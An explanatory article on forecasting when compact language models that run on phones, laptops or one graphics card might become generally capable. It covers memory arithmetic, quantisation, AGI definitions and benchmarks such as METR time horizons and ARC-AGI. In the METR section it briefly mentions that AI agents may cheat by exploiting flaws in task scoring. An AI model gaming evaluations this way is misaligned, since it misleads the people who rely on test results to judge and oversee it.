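# When compact AI models might become generally capable, and how to measure it

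## What makes a model compact: parameters, memory and computation

A compact general-purpose model is a language model small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. People already use such models to draft text, write code and answer questions without sending data to a company's servers. Nobody knows when one will be able to do most of the cognitive work people do. Forecasts of that date are hard to compare, partly because forecasters mean different things by "small".

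A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps. The core of the program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, and these numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. A model with 27 billion parameters (27B for short) is essentially a list of 27 billion numbers, plus a fairly short piece of code that combines them with the input.

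Training sets a model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the training algorithm runs the model on very large datasets and adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. Developing a leading system from scratch this way now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the parameters. Training takes place in a data centre before release, while inference happens every time somebody submits a question. A phone only has to handle inference, so a compact model can run on one even if it was very expensive to train.

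A model can run on a person's own device only if its weights are on that device, so most compact models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. The strongest models are mostly available only through paid services, and their developers seldom disclose how many parameters the models have. The frontier is the best performance of any model, of any size, at a given date.

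### Four meanings of "small"

The most common measure of a model's size is the number of parameters it stores. A dense model uses all of its parameters to produce each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is split into blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. In Inkling, an open-weight model from the company Thinking Machines, most layers contain 256 experts, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes on model architectures. The router selects 6 of these for each token, and 2 further experts are always on. Inkling stores 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion, or about 4.2%, are active for any one token.

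The number of stored parameters determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may select any expert for the next token. Each active parameter adds roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The number of active parameters also largely determines speed on home hardware, because the chip has to read all of them from memory to generate each token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

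Product names are a poor guide to how compact a model is. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, an announcement on the main site for sharing open models, introduces Inkling-Small, a version with 276 billion stored and 12 billion active parameters. Compared with Gemma 4 31B, a dense model from Google, Inkling-Small does less than half as much computation per token but needs about nine times as much memory.

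| Model | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 15.5 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26 billion | about 4 billion | 13 GB |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 138 GB |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | about 488 GB |

Memory is separate from either parameter count because developers can store the same parameters at higher or lower precision. The computation needed for an answer also depends on how many tokens the model produces, so these three figures alone do not determine it. Recent models often generate long written reasoning before they reply, which is the main form of test-time computation (the computation a model uses while answering). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from test-time computation and from further training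 after the main run, rather than from larger models alone. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year, with some models averaging 20,000 tokens.

With outputs of that length, a smaller model can use more computation than a larger one. Suppose that Gemma 4 31B answers a question directly in 500 tokens, while the sparser Gemma 4 model, with about 4 billion active parameters, first generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The sparser model is smaller on every line of the table, but it uses about five times as much computation on the answer. In some designs, parameter counts are an even weaker guide to computation. The smallest Inkling model, which Thinking Machines' *Inkling* page lists at 26.4 billion stored and 3.4 billion active parameters, is a looped transformer. It passes each token through the same layers more than once,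 so a count of distinct active parameters can understate the computation per token.

Researchers have not agreed on a size limit for "small" models. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, along with definitions based only on whether a model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, found published limits from 5 to 30 billion and proposed a narrower class of "tiny" models, below about 3 billion. They chose this limit because the most common memory size in consumer hardware is 8 GB, and a 3B model at 16 bits per parameter takes 6 to 7 GB. That argument is sound for 16 bits, but most people who run models at home use far fewer bits per parameter, which lets 8 GB hold several times as many parameters.

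From here on, "compact model" means a general-purpose language model that runs on one consumer device and has about 40 billion stored parameters or fewer. The 40 billion figure comes from the memory calculation below.

### How much memory a model takes

The space that the weights occupy is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For a model with 27 billion parameters:

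- at 16 bits, 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB;
- at 4 bits, 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB;
- at 1.125 bits, 27 × 1.125 ÷ 8 = about 3.8 GB.

Developers usually release models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation lowers this number by replacing each parameter with the nearest of a small set of permitted values. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, four bits 16, and one bit two. This rounding loses some accuracy, and Google tells Gemma 4 users that lower-precision versions use less memory, computation and power but are generally less capable. The size of the loss has to be measured by testing, and it may vary between tasks.

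The figure of 1.125 bits per weight comes from the way extreme quantisation stores a model. One bit records only whether a weight is positive or negative. To give the weights a magnitude, the format groups them in blocks of 128 and stores one 16-bit scale for each block, which adds 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits per weight. The model card *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit* on Hugging Face describes this format and a second one for Apple computers, which stores two 16-bit numbers per block and therefore uses 1.25 bits per weight.

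Model files tend to be larger than their labels suggest, because they include scales of this kind and often keep sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, from PrismML, a company that sells compression technology, lists a good 4-bit build of a 27B model at 18 GB, or more than 5 bits per parameter. At exactly 4 bits, it would be 13.5 GB. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* cites a "2-bit" build of the same model that averages 2.8 bits. Anyone checking a claim that a model fits a device should use the file size.

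Then there is the memory that the model needs while it runs. For every token in a conversation it computes intermediate values that later tokens will draw on. The software keeps these rather than computing them afresh at each step, and the store, known as the key-value cache or KV cache, grows with the length of the text. The runtime software needs some room as well. Epoch AI therefore models the total as

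$$\text{memory} = \text{weights} + \text{KV cache} + \text{overhead}$$

and fills in typical values: 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, 6.6 GiB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB of overhead. (A GiB, or binary gigabyte, is about 7% larger than a decimal one.) A graphics card sold as having 24 GB has 22.4 GiB. A 27B model takes 13.6 GiB for its weights, which with cache and overhead makes 22.2, so 27 billion parameters is about the ceiling for that card. For a 32 GB card the same sum gives about 40 billion.

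The ceiling depends on the assumed text length. For an output of 20,000 tokens, Epoch AI puts the cache at 15 GiB. On a 32 GB card, that leaves just under 13 GiB for weights, or about 25 billion parameters. A forecaster who assumes both a 40B model and very long reasoning on this card may be counting the same memory twice. Weights and cache compete less for memory in newer architectures. Epoch AI's figure assumes a conventional design. According to Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* model card, the Gemma 4 models alternate layers that cover the whole text with layers that cover only a window of recent tokens. The second kind needs much less cache. Users can also move part of a model out of the card's memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

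### What each device can hold

The table applies this arithmetic to four devices. The right-hand column is an estimate for 4-bit weights that allows for the cache, the overhead and the operating system.

| Device | Memory | Parameters that fit at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | 8–16 GB | roughly 4 to 8 billion |
| Basic laptop | 16 GB | roughly 15 billion |
| Top consumer graphics card | 32 GB | up to about 40 billion |
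| Premium laptop | 128 GB | roughly 150 to 200 billion |

Phones have less memory available for a model than their specifications suggest. Sood and Savelka list 8 GB for the iPhone 17, 12 GB for the iPhone 17 Pro and 16 GB for the Pixel 10 Pro, but PrismML says that a 12 GB iPhone lets an app use only about 6 GB, which the weights must share with the cache. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) put the practical limit for phones at about 4 billion parameters, at 8 bits each. Halving the precision roughly doubles that limit. At 1.125 bits even a 27B model fits, as PrismML's compressed Bonsai 27B does. The Decoder, citing PrismML's own white paper, reports that this model generates about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. At that rate 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take half an hour, so the computation needed per answer can limit what a phone can do even when the model fits in memory.

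On a 16 GB laptop such as the basic MacBook Air, the model shares memory with the operating system and every open program. If those take up 5 GB, and cache and overhead take another 3 GB, the remaining 8 GB holds about 15 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The 32 GB graphics card in these calculations is the RTX 5090. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists its memory, and Epoch AI gives its price as under $2,500. The 40-billion-parameter limit is based on this card because it has the most memory of any device that still counts as ordinary consumer hardware.

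Laptops with 128 GB of memory also exist, though Sood and Savelka place them in a "premium price tier only", and one could in principle hold Inkling-Small. Hugging Face's *Inkling Small MLX Mixed 2bit* page documents a volunteer's conversion of that model to about 2 bits per parameter, which occupied about 85 GB once loaded. However, the converted model was tested on a server chip, with only a sum, a riddle and a short piece of code, so the test shows how much memory the model needs but little about how well it would work on a laptop.

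Machines of this kind suit mixture-of-experts models because they have plenty of memory but read from it more slowly than a top graphics card does. On machines with less memory, dense models have the advantage. Epoch AI notes that a sparse model, such as a mixture of experts, outperforms a dense one with the same number of active parameters but underperforms a dense one with the same total. Limiting total parameters in a comparison therefore favours dense models, while limiting active parameters favours sparse ones.

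### What a forecast has to specify

"One consumer device" thus covers models from about 4 billion to about 200 billion parameters. A forecast that doesn't specify the device can come true on a premium laptop years before it does on a phone, so its author can judge it by whichever device makes it look correct.

According to AI Engineer's summary of his talk at its 2026 World's Fair, Ahmad Osman forecast that one RTX 5090, with 32 GB of memory, would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, by late 2027. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model with, by Raschka's count, 744 billion stored parameters, of which 40 billion are active. Osman was explicit that he meant a future, more efficient model, not GLM-5.2 itself. Even at 1.125 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 would need about 105 GB, so quantisation alone cannot fit it on the card. Someone still has to choose the tests for judging whether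 a new model is as capable as GLM-5.2.

A forecast also has to define which tools the model may use. A language model on its own only turns text into text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from its harness, the surrounding code that builds its prompts, runs tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and feeds the results back in. A harness takes little memory but can change results a great deal. Web search matters most for compact models, which have less room to store facts and can look up some of what they lack. A forecast that allows search therefore sets an easier target than one for a device with no internet connection.

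The tools a compact model is permitted to use should exclude larger models. PrismML recommends hybrid systems that handle routine and private tasks on the device and send the hardest steps to frontier models in the cloud. This makes sense for a product, but in a forecast about compact models it would credit the small model with the large one's work.

Reasoning length needs a limit too, in tokens or minutes. Suppose one forecaster predicts when an 8B model running offline on a phone, with at most a minute per answer, will pass some test of general capability. Another predicts when a model of up to 40B on a 32 GB card, with web search and up to an hour per task, will pass the same test. Any model that meets the first set of conditions also meets the second, so the second date cannot be later than the first and could be much earlier. The two forecasts could differ by several years only because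 they answer different questions.

### Two routes to a compact general model

The first generally capable model might be very large, and developers might then shrink it into a compact one. Or a compact model might become generally capable before any larger model does.

Shrinking a model can mean quantisation, which keeps the number of parameters but uses fewer bits to store each one. More often it means distillation, which is training a new, smaller model to match the larger one. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) describes the simple version, where the large model generates a high-quality dataset and the small model trains on it. More elaborate versions also use the large model's internal values, so they require access to its weights or something close to that.

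Erdil's history of frontier models gives this route some support. Models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, released in March 2023, but later models were smaller. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, and thought it likely that developers had distilled both from larger models. He inferred these sizes from prices and response speeds, and allows that the GPT-4o figure could be off by a factor of two, but even at twice the estimate it would be much smaller than GPT-4. Both estimates are still far above 40 billion parameters.

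The direct route is to train a small model for longer. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so a developer with more computation available can hold the size fixed and increase the tokens. This is called overtraining, because a larger model trained on fewer tokens could reach the same capability with less training computation. Overtraining is worthwhile when a model will serve many users, since a smaller model needs less computation each time it runs. Long reasoning at the time of use can then add capability without adding parameters.

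Erdil doubted that more computation at answer time can fully make up for a model's smaller size. He argued that if a small and a large model have the same computation budget for answering, the large one should pull ahead as the budget grows, because the small one may lose coherence over long texts or lack the pattern recognition that harder problems need. This was a judgement from 2024 rather than a measurement, and compact models have improved considerably since. The routes to capability also overlap in practice. Much of the synthetic data used to train small models comes from larger ones, so the abilities of a small model trained on it depend partly on those larger models.

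The choice of route still changes how one calculates a date. If a large model must come first, the forecaster needs a date for general capability at the frontier and then adds the lag before compact models reach the same score. The resulting forecast includes all the uncertainty about that frontier date. If a small model can get there directly, the forecaster can measure how fast capability rises at a fixed size and extend that trend to the chosen threshold, without needing a frontier date.

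## Choosing a measure of general capability

To predict from a trend when compact models will become generally capable, forecasters must first choose a threshold. They use three different ones, often without stating which. The first is matching a particular older frontier model, such as GPT-4. The second is matching the best model available at the time of comparison. The third is matching people across most cognitive work, which is closest to what "generally capable" suggests.

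An older model is the easiest target to judge against because its capability doesn't change. Ahmad Osman's forecast that one graphics card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 uses such a target. The current frontier keeps advancing, so compact models can overtake one older model after another and still be as far behind the best models as before. A compact model that matched the current frontier would normally match the older models too.

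Whether a compact model matches the best models is a separate question from whether it matches people. If the best models can't yet do most cognitive work, a compact model could equal them and still fall short of people. Once the best models are far ahead of people, a compact model could do most human work while remaining well behind the frontier, and could even score below an old frontier model on some tests. In *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) describe current systems as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. For example, GPT-4 can recall obscure facts from more fields than any one person can, but a compact model could do a person's job without matching that recall.

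### Criteria written for forecasters

Two questions on a public forecasting website supply the criteria behind many published AGI dates. The easier one opened in January 2020 and now has the title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). Its early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

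- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people in typed conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the answer is the trophy);
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
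- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. This excludes a bundle of specialised programs, so a compact model could not pass by handing the video game to a separate program built to play it.

These criteria reward stored facts very little, which suits compact models. But they are mostly short tasks, and a system could pass all of them without being able to complete a week-long office project. The limit on SAT training data is also hard to check, because most developers don't publish what they trained on. Under the Metaculus rules, a confident, credible statement by the developers can settle the question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by vote.

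The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves its wording as of March 2026. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges may send text, images and audio and deliberately ask difficult questions. With suitable robotic hardware, it has to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It also has to average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. A copy of the question on the betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the remaining criterion, a score of 90% on interview-level programming problems from a set called APPS.

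The question resolves only once all four conditions hold. If robotics is the slowest to develop, the question will resolve years after software can do most cognitive work. That delay is irrelevant to a forecast about compact language models.

The Manifold copy has an older, stricter version of the exam criterion, which requires at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average. Without that minimum, a model that scored 95% in 53 subjects and guessed at random in the other four, for about 25% each, would still average just over 90%. MMLU scores also depend heavily on stored facts, and the best models have scored around 90% since 2024, so the test no longer separates them. Developers often publish compact models' results on exams and programming sets like these, but neither question has a public scoreboard that covers all its criteria, for models of any size.

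The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a much more demanding definition. The institute asked its expert panel when most panel members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, requires autonomous systems to outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work. A system could meet OpenAI's definition while failing in many occupations, but the institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends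 on whichever one AI masters last.

A compact model would have little trouble meeting the cost condition. If a professional costs $60 an hour, the system is allowed to cost $300 an hour, and the electricity for a graphics card costs well under a dollar an hour. The first condition is harder to meet, and no standard test exists for it. The panel members would judge from whatever evidence they had seen. Stored knowledge helps indirectly, because professionals need to know their fields, but the definition doesn't forbid looking things up. It also doesn't limit size, so a "system" could combine several large models with web search.

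### A score modelled on human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated person. To make this measurable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over decades by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The definition divides ability into ten domains and gives each 10 points out of 100.

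| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, finding rules, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
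| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent and accurate recall | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage come from tests such as asking the system, a day later, for the name of someone it has met. GPT-5 could keep track of a long conversation but retained nothing from it afterward. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of very long texts in place of memory a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. On a compact model, this workaround also uses up scarce computer memory.

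They put web search in the same category, since it makes up for unreliable recall. About 14 of the 100 points depend directly on stored facts, with ten for general knowledge and four for recalling things without inventing them. GPT-5 earned none of the four points for recall. A compact model with search may therefore be more useful than its score suggests. The score without search is more relevant for a phone with no connection.

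Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores because the total can hide a complete failure in one domain. A system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights on similar grounds. A system with 90% on speed and zero on storage gets nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent.

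Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as $p$ falls. The formula becomes the geometric mean at $p = 0$ (multiply the scores and take the $n$th root) and the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. Suppose a compact model scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in general knowledge. Its ordinary average is 82%, its geometric mean 72% and its harmonic mean 50%. The choice of $p$ therefore determines whether the model appears nearly human or only halfway there.

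Fourati averages the results over all $p$ from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% (his edition of the scores is one point higher) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. When he raised GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30% and changed nothing else, the result rose substantially. The exact figures warrant some caution because any zero makes the geometric mean zero. His formula therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's reported geometric mean of 16% depends on the number chosen. He also observes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support for his measure, because percentages on two unrelated scales can agree by chance.

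The definition describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also means two careful graders can reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging AGI claims, notes that the weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores are all still open to choice. The published scores cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a forecaster who wants to use this measure for compact models would have to arrange to have them graded.

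### Unfamiliar puzzles and learning from experience

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to remove stored knowledge from the comparison. In the first two versions, the model gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games. The model gets no instructions and must act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Business Standard notes that human testers solve essentially all of these games.

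In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's flagship model, in a run that cost about $26,000. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that surrounds the model during the test. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and the other also lets it retain its internal reasoning from one move to the next. A forecast about ARC-AGI-3 that doesn't specify a harness could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on which harness is used.

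Even the higher score doesn't demonstrate general intelligence. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the test's organisers stress that closed, predictable puzzle worlds don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real one. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The test could also mislead about compact models. Public ARC competitions have run entries offline on limited hardware, which suits small models, but entrants can train a model specifically for the puzzles, and a high score from such a model is not evidence of broad ability.

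Learning from experience is a separate ability, and few tests measure it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced one in July called EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. A model that learned from its mistakes should get better with each attempt, but Epoch AI has so far found little evidence that models do.

Improvement between attempts matters more here than how well the model plays. A model could play well from the start because it reasons well or has read about the game, and still learn nothing. A weak compact model might fail every attempt, and then nobody could tell whether it can't learn or the game is too hard for it. The July announcement reports no results for compact models. It also describes only one game, so improvement at it wouldn't establish that a model could learn a new job.

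### How composite indices work

Most comparisons between models use an index that combines many tests into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, published by a company that compares AI models, is a weighted average over a fixed list of tests and covers many compact models. The company changes the list from time to time and gives the index a new version number. A model's score can then drop even though the model hasn't changed, so a threshold score is hard to interpret unless it is given with the index version.

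A plain average only works if every model takes every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index allows for gaps by using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model a capability $C_m$ and each test a difficulty $D_b$, and estimates all of them together from the available results. The expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

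where $a_b$ describes how sharply the test separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half marks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models took both tests.

The units are arbitrary. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no margin of error, because those two models fix the scale. A gap of ten points is half the distance between them, and doesn't mean that one model is 7% more capable than another. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so gaps can be roughly converted into time.

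Epoch AI scores many compact models, but some of the estimates are imprecise. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the 90% interval runs from 127.5 to 139.4. Those 12 points equal about ten months of frontier progress, so a lag estimated from this model alone could be wrong by most of a year. The interval for Gemma 4 31B is narrower. It spans about five points, or a little over four months of progress.

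The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This is a reasonable approximation when models that are better at mathematics are also better at most other things. Compact models may be an exception if they reason well but know fewer facts. The index will overrate such a model if most of its available results come from mathematics tests, and underrate it if most come from knowledge exams.

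The index's mix of tests also changes. Once most models get nearly full marks on a test, researchers learn little from it and need harder ones. In July 2026, Epoch AI added seven more benchmarks. New tests can change the estimates for models already in the table, so forecasters should state which dated edition will settle their forecast.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

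METR first works out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. METR uses expert estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable timings for them.

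Next, METR connects the model to tools and runs it six times on every task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Staff check the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The results form a cloud of points, with human time on one axis and the model's success rate on the other. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the decline:

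$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is one half. Because the logarithm is base 2, each doubling of task length moves the same distance along the curve.

For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 0.7, the curve predicts success on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of 30-minute tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. A second model with the same 50% horizon but a steepness of 1.4 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The second model is more dependable on short tasks, so a forecast should state the success rate along with the task length.

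A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish such tasks faster than people do, and their chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

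Stored facts help only a little on this measure because the tasks are self-contained and come with tools, though METR says that agents finish faster partly because they need to look up fewer things. The larger problem is that the result may not extend far beyond software, since METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's human times also resemble those of a new hire with no background in a project, and someone who knows the project would often be much quicker. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

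The test has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models well. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current task set, which it has already enlarged once. In March 2026 it also corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected earlier results. Hardly anyone has measured compact models this way. METR concentrates on frontier models, and the open-weight models in its update log include gpt-oss-120b, which is about three times the 40-billion-parameter limit, and Qwen models of unstated size.

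### A forecasting question written out in full

| Measure | What it counts | Rewards stored facts? | Compact models scored? | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | four mostly short tasks by one system | very little | on some parts | a developer's statement can settle it |
| "First general AI" | conversation, robotics, exams, code | heavily, in the exam | on some parts | robotics may decide the date |
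| Forecasting Research Institute | beating top professionals in every non-physical job | indirectly | no | depends on a panel's opinion |
| *A Definition of AGI* | ten human mental abilities | about 14 points of 100 | not in the published scores | the total can hide a zero |
| ARC-AGI | solving unfamiliar puzzles | hardly | in competitions, often after special training | the harness can change the score greatly |
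| EBR-bench | improvement over repeated play | little | not in the launch announcement | covers a single game |
| Artificial Analysis index | average over many tests | depends on the tests | yes | scores change with the version |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | one ability estimated from many tests | depends on the tests | yes | wide margins for some small models |
| METR time horizon | length of software task | a little | hardly | may not apply to other work |

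For the third target, matching people, *A Definition of AGI* is the most practical starting point. It compares a model with people instead of with other models, and it shows which abilities are missing. It needs some additional rules before a forecaster can use it:

> Will a compact model be generally capable by 31 December 2030? An eligible model's weights must be available for anyone to download by that date. It may store at most 40 billion parameters, including any helper models for speech or images. Everything must run on one graphics card, with all the weights held in its 32 GB of memory. The model may run code and keep files on the same machine, in a folder that starts empty and persists between sessions. It may not use the internet, other models or human help. It has up to one hour for each test item, or less if the item sets a shorter limit. The test is the ten-domain assessment in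 *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), with its original scoring weights and with new questions written after the model's release. The model passes if it scores at least 90% overall and at least 70% in every domain. The forecasting platform will appoint three graders with no ties to the developer. They will grade separately, and the median of their scores in each domain will count. The platform will test the three eligible models with the highest Epoch Capabilities Index scores on 31 December 2030 and publish the results by 31 March 2031. The question resolves Yes if any of them passes and No if none does. If the tests don't take place, the question is void.

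The 70% minimum is needed because a model could otherwise score zero in one domain and still reach the 90% total. New questions make it harder for a developer to pass by training on the test. The folder starts empty because a local copy of an encyclopaedia would let the model look up much of the general knowledge that the test is meant to measure. A forecaster who thinks such a copy is fair should write a separate question and expect an earlier date. The rule for choosing and testing models prevents the question from resolving No only because nobody ran the test.

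The same question can fit Osman's target if the test and threshold are changed. Epoch AI scores GLM-5.2 at 152.0, so the question could resolve Yes if an eligible model scores at least 152.0 on the edition of the index that gives GLM-5.2 that score, with later models added but the scale unchanged. That version would be much easier to settle, but a Yes would show only that a compact model had caught up with one large model from June 2026.

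## Testing what current compact models can do

Until someone runs a full assessment of general capability on compact models, forecasters have to rely on the scores that developers, testing companies and individual users publish. These scores are easy to misread because two people can report a result for Qwen3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after running different model files with different reasoning limits on different versions of a test.

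### A procedure for testing a compact model

A tester should first identify the exact build, meaning the particular file of weights and the precision at which it stores them, because one model name can cover several builds. The Decoder lists three sizes for the larger version of Bonsai 27B, PrismML's compressed model: about 5.9 GB in theory, 7.2 GB in the format for llama.cpp (a free program for running models at home) and 8.49 GB in the format for Apple's MLX software. Many published scores come from models running in data centres, where memory is plentiful. A home user will probably download a compressed build, which may do worse. The tester should record the file's name and size, and the version of the software that ran it.

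Next, fix the tools and the reasoning budget. Most recent models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and the choice can matter as much as the model. On Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page, the same model has four scores on the company's Intelligence Index:

| Reasoning setting | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13.3 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 |
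| Highest | 20 | 28.8 |

The highest setting doubles the score and slightly more than doubles the time. Most of the gain comes from going from no reasoning to a little. The score of 20 doesn't apply to a forecast that allows a phone one minute per answer. Every model in a comparison should also use the same harness.

The questions should be private or newer than the model. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public set of 500 real programming problems, no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI has rated it "Flawed" since September. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also checked 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had test cases that reject correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty test cases lower them, so nobody can correct a published score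 by subtracting a few points. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a compact model has caught up with larger ones.

Then repeat the runs and work out the margin of error. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the 95% margin is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

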